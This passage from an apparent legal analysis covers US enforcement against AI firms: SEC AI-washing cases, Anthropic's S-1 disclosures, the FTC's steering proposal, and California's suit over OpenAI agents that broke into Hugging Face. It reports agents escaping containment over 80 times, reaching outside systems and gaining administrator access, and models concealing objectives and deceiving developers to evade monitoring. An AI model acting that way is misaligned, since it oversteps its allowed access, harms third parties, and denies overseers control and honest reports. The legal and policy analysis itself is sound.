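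The falsehood must be material, meaning that a reasonable investor would very likely consider it important. For uncertain events, the Supreme Court held in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that materiality depends on both the probability of the event and its size. The SEC must also show that the speaker meant to deceive or, in most courts, was extremely reckless. If the company was offering securities, the SEC can instead use Section 17(a) of the Securities Act, parts of which require only negligence. The SEC never has to show that an investor believed the statement or lost money.

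These rules apply to private companies too, because a share in a start-up is a security even if no exchange lists it. For a private laboratory, it may be unclear whether a statement was connected with a sale. A slide in a pitch to investors clearly is, but a blog post about safety for the general public might not be.

Unlike a hacking charge, a securities case over an agent incident would not depend on whether anyone intended the break-in, because the offense is a person's false statement to investors. Suppose an agent escapes from a laboratory's test environment on Monday, and on Thursday the finance chief, who has read the incident report, tells investors in a funding round that no agent has ever got out. The finance chief has lied to them even if the escape was an accident.

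### What the AI-washing cases punished

The SEC brought its first AI-washing cases in March 2024, against two small investment advisers. Delphia, which paid $225,000, had said that its AI used clients' spending and social media data to choose investments, when it used no such data. Global Predictions, which paid $175,000, had called itself the first regulated AI financial advisor. StoneTurn, a consultancy, notes that the SEC described patterns of exaggeration at both firms, and infers that a company with systemic failures runs a greater risk than one with a single misleading statement.

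In January 2025 the SEC settled with Presto Automation without fining it. Presto, a listed company, sold restaurants a voice system for taking drive-through orders. It had not told investors that another company owned and ran the AI in its early units. It later claimed that the system eliminated human order-taking, although people had to step in on most orders.

In April 2025, the SEC and the Justice Department both charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the private company Nate, over a scheme that had raised more than $40 million. Nate's app supposedly used AI to complete online purchases, and Saniger claimed automation rates above 90 percent, according to State of AI's *AI-Washing Liability*. Prosecutors put the true rate at effectively zero and said contract workers in the Philippines had been making the purchases by hand.

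A year later, federal prosecutors in Brooklyn unsealed an indictment of the former chief executive and finance chief of iLearningEngines, which sold what it called an AI platform for workplace training. Debevoise's *DOJ Signals AI Prosecution Priorities with Charges Against AI Technology Company Executives* (2026) sets out the allegations. The company reported about $421 million of revenue for 2023, and prosecutors say sham customers accounted for at least 90 percent of it. Investors' money allegedly went to those customers and came back as reported sales. In August 2024 an investment research firm accused the company of inventing customers, and the shares fell by more than half. The company filed for bankruptcy that December.

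Prosecutors presented this as an AI case, saying that the defendants had exploited excitement over the AI boom. Debevoise acknowledges that the alleged fraud was ordinary accounting fraud and did not concern the AI, but still expects closer scrutiny of what companies say about AI. The indictment is only weak evidence for that, since prosecutors would have charged a company in any other industry for the same conduct.

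In all these cases an investigator could check the central claim against the company's records, for example by counting the purchases that went through without human help. Safety claims are usually harder to check.

### What the SEC has put first

In February 2025 the SEC replaced its crypto and cyber unit with a Cyber and Emerging Technologies Unit. The law firm Porter Hedges lists seven priorities for the unit, beginning with fraud committed using emerging technologies such as AI and ending with fraudulent disclosure about cybersecurity by public companies. That May, SEC officials called "rooting out" AI washing an immediate priority, according to DLA Piper's *SEC emphasizes focus on “AI washing” despite perceived enforcement slowdown* (2025).

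David Woodcock, who became enforcement director in May 2026, has gone further, saying on 30 October that the SEC was examining the disclosures of AI companies themselves, as Prentice (2026) reported for Reuters in *US SEC’s top cop says agency is monitoring AI corporate disclosures*. If companies do not give investors accurate information about material matters, he said, "then enforcement will be present". He spoke amid investors' fears that circular deals, in which AI companies fund one another's purchases, were feeding a bubble. Woodcock wants companies to give the full picture of potential risks, which could include safety, but nothing he told Reuters suggests that safety is his first priority.

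The SEC also brought fewer enforcement actions, filing 348 in the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, down from 583 two years earlier, according to *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) by WilmerHale, a law firm that defends companies in these cases. Civil penalties fell from $2.1 billion to $343 million. WilmerHale warns clients against assuming that their risk has fallen, because the SEC's leaders see the year as a starting point and want staff to open more cases that fit their priorities. These priorities are fraud, market manipulation, insider trading, false financial reporting and abuses of investors' trust, with a focus on small investors. The SEC (2026) also stresses individual accountability, and says that two-thirds of its standalone cases charged at least one person.

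The SEC's most recent cases mostly fit that description. In August it brought 38 actions over false filings by firms posing as legitimate American investment advisers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for August 2026* (2026). That month it also won most of a case against the former head of RTI Surgical, who knew that the company was shipping orders early to meet revenue targets and knew the risks this posed to future revenue, but did not adequately tell investors. An AI laboratory's chief executive who knew that a test setup kept letting AI agents escape, and reassured investors anyway, would be in a similar position.

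### From "we use AI" to "our AI is safe"

Presto's claim about replacing human order-takers was false because humans were taking most of the orders. "Our AI is safe" is harder to prove false because the speaker hasn't said how safe, or against what. Courts treat statements differently depending on how much they commit the speaker to.

| What a developer might tell investors | How a court would probably treat it |
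|---|---|
| "Safety is at the heart of everything we do" | Puffery, too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on |
| "We believe our safeguards are adequate" | Opinion, misleading if the speaker does not believe it or hides serious evidence against it |
| "We run every hacking test without an internet connection" | Fact, false if one test had a connection |
| "Our agents could someday escape from a test" | Risk warning, misleading if one has already escaped and investors don't know |

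The rule on opinions comes from *Omnicare* (2015), in which a pharmacy company had told investors that it believed its contracts were legal. The Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement just because it turns out to be wrong, but that it can still mislead if the speaker leaves out facts about its basis that an investor would expect to hear. If a developer's finance chief honestly believed that the safeguards were adequate and told investors so, but left out that the developer's own testers had reported in writing that the safeguards failed, the SEC would have a case.

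The closest precedent for safety claims is the SEC's 2023 suit against SolarWinds, a software company whose product hackers had used to break into its customers' networks. In July 2024 a federal judge in New York dismissed most of the suit, finding that the company's press releases, blog posts and podcasts were too general to count as fraud and that its risk warnings were adequate. The judge kept the claim about a security statement on the company's website. The statement described specific practices, such as access controls and password rules, that employees allegedly knew the company did not follow. SolarWinds had written it for customers, but investors could read it too.

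A frontier developer's published safety framework resembles that website statement, at least where it describes tests the developer already runs. The SEC could also argue negligence if a developer made an honest mistake in a document offering shares, such as wrongly stating that its test environment had no internet access, an error Anthropic made in what it told its models.

However, the SEC dropped the SolarWinds case in November 2025. Holland & Knight (2025) notes that neither the company nor its security chief paid a penalty or accepted an injunction, and sees the outcome as close to a complete win for them. A future SEC could still cite the judge's reasoning, though other judges need not follow it.

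The SEC would also have to show that an agent incident was material, meaning that it mattered to investors. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, which is roughly $180 million a day. If cleaning up after a runaway agent cost $10 million, that would be less than two hours' revenue, and no investor would care about the sum. Investors might care a great deal, however, if customers left or regulators stepped in. An incident also matters less to the shareholders of a conglomerate, so an escape that would be material for Anthropic might not be for Alphabet, since Google's AI models are only one part of its business.

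### What Anthropic has told investors

Anthropic made its registration statement public on 26 October 2026. The risk section takes up 93 of its 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 pages in the filing by SpaceX, which owns xAI (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). Anthropic's risk section has about 69,800 words, while the equivalent section of Meta's filing has 15,600 (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). At 250 words a minute, an investor would need more than four and a half hours to read Anthropic's.

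In its S-1, Anthropic warns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that autonomous systems might do harm at scale with nobody intervening. It also admits, in passages Nolan (2026) quotes in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result".

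Anthropic told prospective investors that customers and users may bring claims when its agents misbehave, and that the liability caps in its contracts may not be "enforceable or adequate". Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents* reports that the company also listed open legal questions, including whether an agent's actions count as a product or a service and when they legally bind whoever deployed it. These warnings concern agents working for customers. The outside organizations that Anthropic's models entered during testing had no part in those tests, so a cap in a customer contract would probably not limit their claims.

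Securities law encourages this kind of candor. A company can protect itself from the FTC by promising consumers less, but a company selling shares protects itself by disclosing more risks. Buyers in a public offering can sue over a material error in the registration statement, and the company cannot defend itself by showing that the error was honest. Anthropic's warnings could also help others, because it told investors that a serious safety incident "involving any frontier AI" could damage its business and would struggle to argue later that its own serious incident was immaterial.

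Even a long list of warnings does not fully protect a company. In 2021 a federal appeals court let shareholders sue Alphabet, which had warned of security problems in general terms without disclosing a flaw it had already found in Google+. Anthropic is less exposed over its agent incidents because it announced them months before filing, so a buyer could hardly claim it had hidden them. It would be more exposed over an incident that it knew about and had not announced.

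Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks Anthropic is "downplaying the danger quite a lot" and notes that its prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly. Nolan calls the same warnings perhaps the wildest from any company going public. Both can be right, since the warnings are extreme for a prospectus but mild compared with what Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says elsewhere. Nolan reports that Amodei puts the probability of AI destroying humanity at between 10 and 25 percent. The statement that AI "could" pose an existential risk is true whether the probability is 0.1 percent or 25 percent, and an investor might well want to know which. But Amodei has given his estimate in public, so the SEC would struggle to show that leaving it out misled anyone.

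### A prospectus is not a safety case

The SEC has some influence before a company goes public. Donohue, a partner at the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth, describes SEC staff using comments on companies' filings to question what they said about AI. A company that wants to sell shares soon has a strong reason to answer, because it cannot sell them until its registration statement takes effect. Staff could ask Anthropic to be more precise about its agent incidents without opening an investigation. But they review the filing, not the models, and the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) carries the standard notice that the SEC has neither approved the shares nor judged the accuracy of the prospectus.

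A company can also disclose a danger and carry on. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic tells investors that its core plan is to have AI improve AI, that it will lose to rivals if it fails at this, and that it will not slow down alone. If Anthropic's description is accurate, someone who thinks the plan is reckless has no complaint under securities law. The SEC would also have no grounds to object if a laboratory disclosed that it tests hacking agents on a live connection and that some will probably escape.

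Investors who read the warnings could demand more caution, or refuse to buy. At Anthropic they could not force it, since the founders' special share carries 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters and a trust will choose most of the board. (The trust's purpose includes safety, so this may be an advantage. But it means that any restraint would come from the company's own governance and not from the market.)

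Investors also bear only part of the risk. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion has a 1 percent chance each year of causing an accident that does $2 trillion of damage to other people. The expected damage is $20 billion a year, but shareholders cannot lose more than the company is worth, so their expected loss is at most $5 billion. Even a share price that perfectly reflected the shareholders' risk would leave out the other $15 billion. Anthropic warns that the whole insurance industry may not be able to cover a catastrophic AI incident. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) argues that AI companies need a second prospectus covering the risks to everyone else. No securities law requires one, so the SEC could not punish a company for declining to write it.

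## What happens when federal and state priorities conflict?

Federal enforcement priorities do not override state law. In *Kansas v. Garcia* (2020), Kansas had convicted three restaurant workers who used other people's Social Security numbers on their tax forms. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that the convictions should be thrown out because they upset federal choices about whom to prosecute. Justice Alito wrote for the majority that federal law takes priority over state law, but that "the criminal law enforcement priorities or preferences of federal officers" do not. So if federal officials decide to leave an AI company alone, a state attorney general can still sue it under state law.

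To overturn a state law, federal officials must persuade a judge that it violates the Constitution or that a federal statute overrides it (preemption). The Trump administration spent much of 2026 trying to overturn state AI laws, but no judge appears to have struck one down at its request. During that time, Florida and California sued OpenAI. California's suit is about the Hugging Face break-in, over which no federal agency has brought a case.

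### A task force to sue the states

Congress twice declined to block state AI regulation by statute in 2025. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ban on such regulation from a budget bill. In November supporters tried to add a similar provision to the annual defense bill, but Congress left it out. A bipartisan group of 36 state attorneys general had opposed the second provision, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025). They argued that states had to be free to apply existing laws and write new ones to address the risks of AI, especially to children.

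On 11 December 2025 the President signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. The order required the Attorney General to set up an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws at odds with the administration's policy of light national regulation, and the Attorney General did so on 9 January 2026. The order also gave the FTC 90 days to explain when a state law that makes companies alter the "truthful outputs" of AI models conflicts with the federal ban on deception.

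An executive order directs federal officials and has no force over the states, so the order did not cancel any state law. But it did make passing one riskier, because a state that regulates AI now has to expect a lawsuit from DOJ as well as from the companies. The order sends the same kind of signal as a priority memo, except that it is meant to deter state legislators.

### Colorado backs down before a ruling

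In 2024, Colorado passed a law requiring companies to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination" when AI helps decide who gets a job, a home, a school place or medical treatment. xAI, which develops the Grok models, sued on 9 April 2026 to block the law, and DOJ moved to join the case on 24 April. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) called this DOJ's first intervention against state regulation of AI.

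DOJ argued that Colorado's AI Act violates the Equal Protection Clause, the constitutional guarantee that the government will treat people equally. According to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, DOJ claimed that the law "compels discrimination" because a company that has to answer for unequal results between groups will start treating people differently by race or sex to even them out. DOJ also argued that the state itself was favoring some groups, because the law exempts algorithms that discriminate to increase diversity or make up for past discrimination.

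Neither argument depends on the executive order or on any federal policy about AI. That makes them stronger in court but limits their use against other state laws. A state law that requires laboratories to report accidents does not sort people by race or sex, so DOJ would need a different legal theory to challenge it.

No judge appears to have ruled on the arguments. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* reported that Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, joined xAI and DOJ in asking the court to pause the case because the legislature might replace the law before it took effect. On 27 April the court agreed and told Weiser not to enforce the law in the meantime. On 14 May the governor signed a replacement that Davis Polk (2026) calls decidedly narrower. It omits the duty of reasonable care, the mandatory risk-management programs and the impact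 assessments, and mostly requires companies to tell people about bad outcomes that an automated system influenced.

The administration therefore got much of what it wanted without winning in court. It is hard to say how much the lawsuit contributed, because Colorado's legislators had already postponed the original law once, in 2025, and the governor had voiced doubts when he signed it. DOJ probably sped up a retreat that had already begun.

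Colorado's replacement law, which carries penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 if Weiser finishes the accompanying rules. His office filed drafts on 11 August and took comments until 26 October (Colorado Attorney General's Office, 2026). But PPC Land (2026), a news site about online advertising, reports that the April order also covers any law amending the original, and lasts until the rulemaking is over and the court has ruled on the case. The new law could therefore take effect with nobody able to enforce it.

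### Minnesota does not

DOJ also sided with xAI in Minnesota, Constantin reported in August (*DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, 2026). Minnesota had banned AI tools that add realistic nudity to pictures of people, with a penalty of $500,000 per violation. xAI argued that the ban violates the First Amendment.

This time the state defended its ban, and on 4 September the judge refused to block it. Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'* quotes the judge as finding "without hesitation" that the balance of equities favored the state. The main reason was xAI's delay. The company waited almost three months after the ban became law and asked for emergency relief three days before the ban took effect, according to AI Challenge Watch's case page, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. The judge did not discuss whether the ban is constitutional, and xAI appealed the same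 day.

A late motion failed despite DOJ's support. Minnesota's law took effect while Colorado's did not, mostly because the two states made different choices. A state whose legislators want to keep their law can defend it for a long time, because a federal lawsuit does not block a state law until a judge agrees to block it.

### The FTC's theory of secret steering

The FTC answered its part of the order on 1 July 2026, nearly four months late, with a nine-page proposal. The *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) applies the ordinary test for deception, but the kind of conduct that the FTC says can mislead consumers is new.

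The reasoning starts with advertising. AI companies tell people that their systems try to give the best and most accurate answer they can. PPC Land reports that the FTC cites Anthropic's description of Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure" and xAI's of Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion". Consumers, the FTC says, have absorbed this message and rely on it when they ask about their health, money and relationships. As evidence it cites a figure that over 90 percent of users do no further fact-checking. (The figure comes from a Forbes column about Anthropic research. It suggests that people trust the answers, but not that they trust them because of the advertising.)

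The FTC concludes that a company probably commits a material deception if it trains its model to put some other goal ahead of accuracy and does not tell anyone. In the FTC's example, a developer makes its model distort factual answers to correct what the developer considers "historical injustices". Customers are then paying for a product that the developer has deliberately made worse than advertised.

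Honest mistakes are not covered. If a model invents a court case because of its technical limits, the company has not steered it. The law firm Spencer Fane adds that the FTC accepts that a system has to balance accuracy against other ordinary goals, such as brevity and clarity, and that users may ask for something untrue, such as a short story.

A company can make its model pursue any goal if it discloses that goal to users clearly, conspicuously and repeatedly. A line in the terms of service is not enough, and neither is a single notice that the company later moves to the fine print. The further the model departs from what users expect, the more prominent the notice has to be.

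The law firm Steptoe sees a significant new theory in the FTC's proposal, because it extends deception from what a company claims about its product to how it designs and optimizes a model. According to an article in Tech Policy Press, the legal analysis covers only statements about AI models, not statements by them, which leaves the "anodyne proposition" that a company must not lie about its chatbot. Both descriptions fit parts of the proposal. The rule against deception is old, but the FTC treats general marketing words such as "accurate" as a promise about every goal in the training process, and a court might not.

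That reading could affect safety work. Suppose a laboratory trains its model to give vague answers about how to make a virus spread more easily, without telling users that the model is holding back. Users who asked for accurate answers would get deliberately worse ones. Nobody at the FTC has suggested punishing this, but PPC Land points out that the proposal does not say where routine safety training ends and forbidden steering begins. A careful laboratory would have the model say openly that it will not help, since an open refusal does not mislead the user.

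### Can a ban on deception cancel a state law?

The FTC (2026) says Colorado's law "appears to coerce" companies into changing what their models produce to serve the state's ideology. It argues that federal regulation displaces the state's rules wherever the two conflict, even without an express statement from Congress. Colorado had already replaced the law by the time of the FTC's announcement. PPC Land reports that the FTC addressed the replacement in a footnote, saying that the new version "poses many of the same concerns".

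A hypothetical company sells software that picks the 100 best candidates out of 1,000 applicants. In the original version, 80 of the 100 do the job well. The company worries about liability in Colorado because the software picks too few women, so it adjusts the scores, and the number who do well falls to 76. The company still advertises "the most accurate hiring tool on the market" and doesn't mention the adjustment.

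The FTC could fairly say that the company has deceived the employers who buy the software. The company could not defend itself by arguing that Colorado's law prompted the change, since Section 5 has no exception for companies that deceive people to comply with a state law.

But the company could have told its customers that it adjusts the scores to reduce differences between men and women. By the FTC's own account of disclosure, it would then have deceived nobody, and it would still have complied with Colorado's law. The direct conflict that the FTC describes would arise only if a state required companies to change their outputs and also forbade them to say so. Colorado's replacement law mostly requires companies to tell people more.

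Federal law can also displace a state law that obstructs Congress's goals, even if a company could comply with both. The FTC would have to argue that Congress meant the ban on deception to guarantee accurate products. That is hard to argue because the law lets a company sell a bad product if it is honest about it.

Courts would also decide the preemption question for themselves. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Food and Drug Administration had written that its rules on drug labels preempted state lawsuits. The Supreme Court did not defer to that view, partly because the agency had not first let the states comment on it. The FTC did ask for comments, but it still has no court ruling that Section 5 displaces a state consumer law of this kind.

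### What the critics said

The FTC took comments until 31 July. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, told it to withdraw the statement, arguing that the FTC had not shown how obeying a state law deceives anyone and had no authority to preempt state laws. The first argument is hard to answer, as the hiring example shows. The second is broader than it needs to be, because a state law that required deception would have to give way to Section 5 whatever the FTC said. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), three digital rights groups, also filed a joint objection.

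The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* disputes the policy's underlying assumption that reducing bias makes a system less accurate. Often, reducing bias improves accuracy. If managers spent years passing over qualified women, software that learned from their decisions will pass over them too, and correcting it will lead to better hires. The Center is right about such cases, but in others equalizing the results does reduce accuracy somewhat, and a buyer would want to know. The FTC would have to measure each adjustment to determine whether it reduces accuracy.

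Sayyed (2026), of the think tank TechFreedom, agreed with the proposal that AI products get no exemption from Section 5 and that the FTC can act against express claims that can be tested and proven false, as it did against DoNotPay, Evolv and Workado. But Sayyed thought other parts of the proposal depart from settled principles. A marketing page that calls a product "accurate" makes a claim that is much harder to test than "98 percent accurate".

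The statement was still a proposal at the end of August, and no final version appears to have come out by early December. The FTC could bring a steering case without one because Section 5 is already law, but it has named no company as a target. For now, the proposal mainly gives companies an argument against state laws they dislike, and gives legislators in other states a reason to write laws that require disclosure without regulating the model's answers.

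### California sues OpenAI

States have also acted where federal authorities have so far brought no case. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a lawsuit over the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in state court in San Francisco, names the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC as defendants.

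California blames the attack on bad management. It alleges that OpenAI knew its models could be destructive and deceptive, yet removed their safeguards for testing and put them in a "flawed and exploitable testing environment" without proper oversight. It also alleges that in the weeks before the attack OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had got out and were using other people's computers, although it had assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control. Bonta's lawyers therefore call the attack "entirely foreseeable" and dismiss talk of rogue AI as science fiction.

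They also list later discoveries that OpenAI's agents had got into reference websites, databases of code that many applications use, and foreign government databases holding health information. Swarms of agents had also attacked OpenAI's own infrastructure and obtained administrator-level access to critical systems.

The complaint's best-known claim is that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted this to Bonta's office. That makes the number hard for the company to dispute, but its meaning is less clear. *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* (Katz, 2026) describes agents that "escaped containment" more than 80 times. The complaint uses the phrase "lost control" and does not claim 80 cyberattacks. A court will need to know in how many of these incidents the agents reached somebody else's computer.

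### The two claims, and why they suit the facts

California relies on two old laws that don't mention AI. The first is its unfair competition law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A practice can be fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public, even if the company did not intend to. The attorney general does not have to show that any customer lost money. The FTC could use a similar theory against companies that break safety promises, but unlike the FTC, California can collect civil penalties for a first breach, up to $2,500 per violation.

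The maximum penalty depends on how a judge counts violations. If each of the 80 losses of control is one violation, the maximum is $200,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. If each Californian who read a misleading safety claim counts as a violation, a million readers would bring the maximum to $2.5 billion. Judges have a lot of freedom in how they count. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, after the trial judge had counted the marketing materials and sales contacts one by one.

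The second claim is public nuisance, meaning a substantial and unreasonable interference with something the whole community has a right to, such as clean air or safe streets. The usual remedy is abatement, an order to remove the danger. A nuisance order could specify how OpenAI must isolate its tests, who must watch them, and when they must stop. No federal agency has used an enforcement power to impose such requirements on a frontier developer.

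This claim also avoids the problem of intent that would probably defeat a federal hacking charge. In a nuisance case, the state can rely on proof that OpenAI knew in general that its models tend to escape. In 2017 a California appeals court held that paint companies had to pay for removing lead paint from homes because they had promoted it while knowing that it was dangerous. The local governments did not have to prove that the companies knew about any particular house. California alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a poorly secured environment. Proof of that would be weak evidence that OpenAI intended to hack Hugging Face but strong evidence that it knew about the hazard. Any losses of control before the attack would add to that evidence, and any after it would help show that the danger continues.

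OpenAI can argue that the break-ins harmed particular companies rather than a right the public shares, and that there is nothing left to abate once it has fixed its test environment. It might also cite the Oklahoma Supreme Court, which in 2021 refused to extend nuisance law to opioid marketing and threw out a $465 million judgment. California judges do not have to follow Oklahoma, and California's nuisance law is broader, but no court seems to have applied the doctrine to software testing.

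OpenAI has said so far that the attack was an accident and that the company learned of it only when Hugging Face got in touch. That account helps OpenAI against a charge of deliberate hacking, but it is nearly an admission in the dispute with California, because Bonta's lawyers cite it as proof of "alarming gaps" in the company's monitoring.

### The fight over the subpoenas

Bonta opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued seven weeks later. He may have moved this quickly because of how OpenAI responded. According to the complaint, the company provided public information, blog posts, and redacted copies of "a few dozen external communications" about selected incidents, but refused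 to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of.

A company can have reasonable grounds for withholding information about incidents. A full list would describe security holes in other people's systems, some of them perhaps still open. Anything OpenAI gives California could also reach the FTC, the Department of Justice and every victim's lawyers, and OpenAI's own lawyers will be considering all of them. But Bonta's lawyers allege that the company withheld the information from regulators who need it to prevent the next incident, and if a judge agrees, OpenAI will have lost a good deal of goodwill by refusing.

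By suing, Bonta also changed how he can get evidence. An investigator who receives only a partial answer to a subpoena has to go to court to enforce it, whereas a plaintiff in a civil case can demand documents, question employees under oath, and ask the judge to punish a party that stalls. If the case survives OpenAI's first motions, the internal messages from July may come out in San Francisco before any federal agency decides what to do.

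### What SB 53 adds

California also has a law written for frontier developers, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Such a company must publish and follow a framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about those risks or its compliance. It must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

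To act on a broken voluntary promise, the FTC has to show that the promise mattered to consumers. Because the state requires companies to follow their frameworks, it only has to show that a company published a commitment and did not keep it.

| California's route | What the state has to show | What it can win |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair competition law | An unlawful or unfair practice, or claims likely to deceive the public | An injunction; up to $2,500 per violation |
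| Public nuisance | A substantial and unreasonable interference with a public right | An order to remove the danger |
| SB 53 | For example, that the company did not follow its own published framework | Up to $1 million per violation |

The first page of Bonta's complaint lists only the unfair competition law and the nuisance statute, not SB 53. He could still use a breach of SB 53 as the "unlawful" practice in his first claim. The allegation that OpenAI broke its own internal policies could support this if those policies were also in its published framework.

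The definitions may explain the omission. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Loss of control over a model is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, and nobody was hurt at Hugging Face. The agents did hide what they were doing, but a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts only if the deception also shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI's lawyers could argue in good faith that the company had nothing to report.

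To close this gap, California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies on 18 September to recommend new safety measures. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reports that these should include outside evaluators and wider reporting that covers "loss-of-control incidents". Mills adds that California has also passed SB 813, under which the state will certify independent organizations to check AI companies' safety claims.

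SB 53's penalties are small for the largest companies. Anthropic took in $1 million about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. A developer also writes its own framework and can weaken it, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. So the law works best against companies that want to look careful, because they will have made commitments specific enough to violate.

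Few of the arguments in the federal campaign against state laws apply to SB 53. The FTC's steering theory concerns laws that make a company change its model's answers, and SB 53 does not require this. DOJ's discrimination arguments do not apply either. A stronger argument would be that SB 53 violates the First Amendment by forcing companies to speak. xAI has made a similar argument against another California law, which requires developers to disclose information about their training data. Jenner & Block reported in the spring that a federal judge had refused to block that law and that xAI's appeal was pending. If xAI wins, SB 53's publication duties will look much less secure.

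### Florida, and who gets there first

State opposition to AI companies crosses party lines. Florida's Republican attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026, more than five months before California's Democratic attorney general did. Fischer's *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* reports the allegation that the company suppressed internal safety warnings and marketed ChatGPT aggressively while hiding serious risks. Uthmeier had earlier announced a subpoena over a mass shooting at Florida State University, in which the gunman had allegedly used ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*. Other attorneys general filed the joint suit over the safety of chatbots for children in October.

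Florida's case, like the October one, is about what the product does to its users. Of these cases, only California's concerns what a laboratory does before release, which is when the agent incidents happened. The number of state suits therefore does not measure the pressure on laboratories over that conduct.

No single government can end OpenAI's legal exposure. The Justice Department's promise not to prosecute does not bind a state, and a settlement with the FTC would not end Bonta's case. Even after a federal criminal trial, the constitutional ban on double jeopardy does not stop a state from bringing charges over the same conduct, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Gamble v. United States* (2019). Some states give defendants more protection. California's penal code, for example, makes an earlier federal conviction or acquittal for the same act a defense. A company that faces several sets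 of demands will usually meet the strictest, so California could end up setting the terms for tests whose effects reach well beyond the state.

A company can usually satisfy both federal and state authorities by meeting the stricter demand, so federal officials who wanted less regulation would have no legal conflict to point to. A conflict could arise if California won an order forbidding OpenAI to test hacking models on a live connection and a federal agency then wanted that test done for national security, because OpenAI could not comply with both. The federal government would have a much stronger argument in that case than it has had against Colorado, because a state generally cannot regulate the federal government's own work. It is unsettled how far that protects a company doing the work for the government.

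## Can companies predict enforcement, and do they respond to it?

A company whose AI agent has broken into someone else's system wants to know whether the law forbids what happened, how likely the government is to bring a case, and how severe the penalty would be. Published enforcement policies help most with predicting the penalty. They give only a rough idea of how likely a case is, and almost no guidance on when a runaway agent's actions put its developer in violation of the law. Companies do seem to respond to the terms of published policies, but the evidence is thin and comes mostly from other industries.

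### What published policies make clearer

The penalty became easier to predict after April 2016, when DOJ started a pilot program that set out what a company would gain by reporting its own foreign bribery. *Trumping Recidivism*, an essay in the Columbia Law Review, quotes results the Deputy Attorney General announced in November 2017. Nine companies had come forward voluntarily. Seven received declinations and gave up their profits, and two signed non-prosecution agreements without a monitor. Of the 15 that had not come forward, 12 pleaded guilty or entered deferred prosecution agreements, and ten had to accept a monitor.

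Companies with milder offenses may have been more willing to disclose them, so disclosure probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Still, lawyers advising companies could see that those that disclosed had done better. After DOJ revised the program at the end of 2017, Ropes & Gray (2018) applied the new terms to the earlier cases. The firm concluded that the outcomes would not have changed much but that the effect of disclosing was now "slightly more predictable".

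The size of a fine is harder to forecast. The U.S. Department of Justice's 2024 post *Transparency in Criminal Division Enforcement*, by the head of the Criminal Division, compares companies that were eligible for discounts under the same policy. The software company SAP got 40 percent off because it cooperated immediately and preserved important evidence. The commodity trader Trafigura got 10 percent off because it was slow and lost evidence. A company can influence the size of its fine, but its lawyers cannot tell it the amount in advance.

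Policies say less about the odds of a case. In May 2025 the Criminal Division listed ten areas it would prioritize, and Gibson Dunn's *Corporate Resolutions 2025 Year-End Update* (2026) checked the year's corporate cases against the list. National security cases followed the announcement most closely. Health care fraud cases against companies rose to seven, but they had already gone from one in 2023 to four in 2024, so the trend was older than the priority. In several other areas, including immigration and drug cartels, DOJ brought few cases against companies and mostly charged individuals. (Investigations take years, so the list may yet turn out to be a better guide than it looks.)

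The President's June 2026 order on AI-assisted hacking suggests to AI companies that enforcement has become more likely, but it doesn't give the earlier or current odds.

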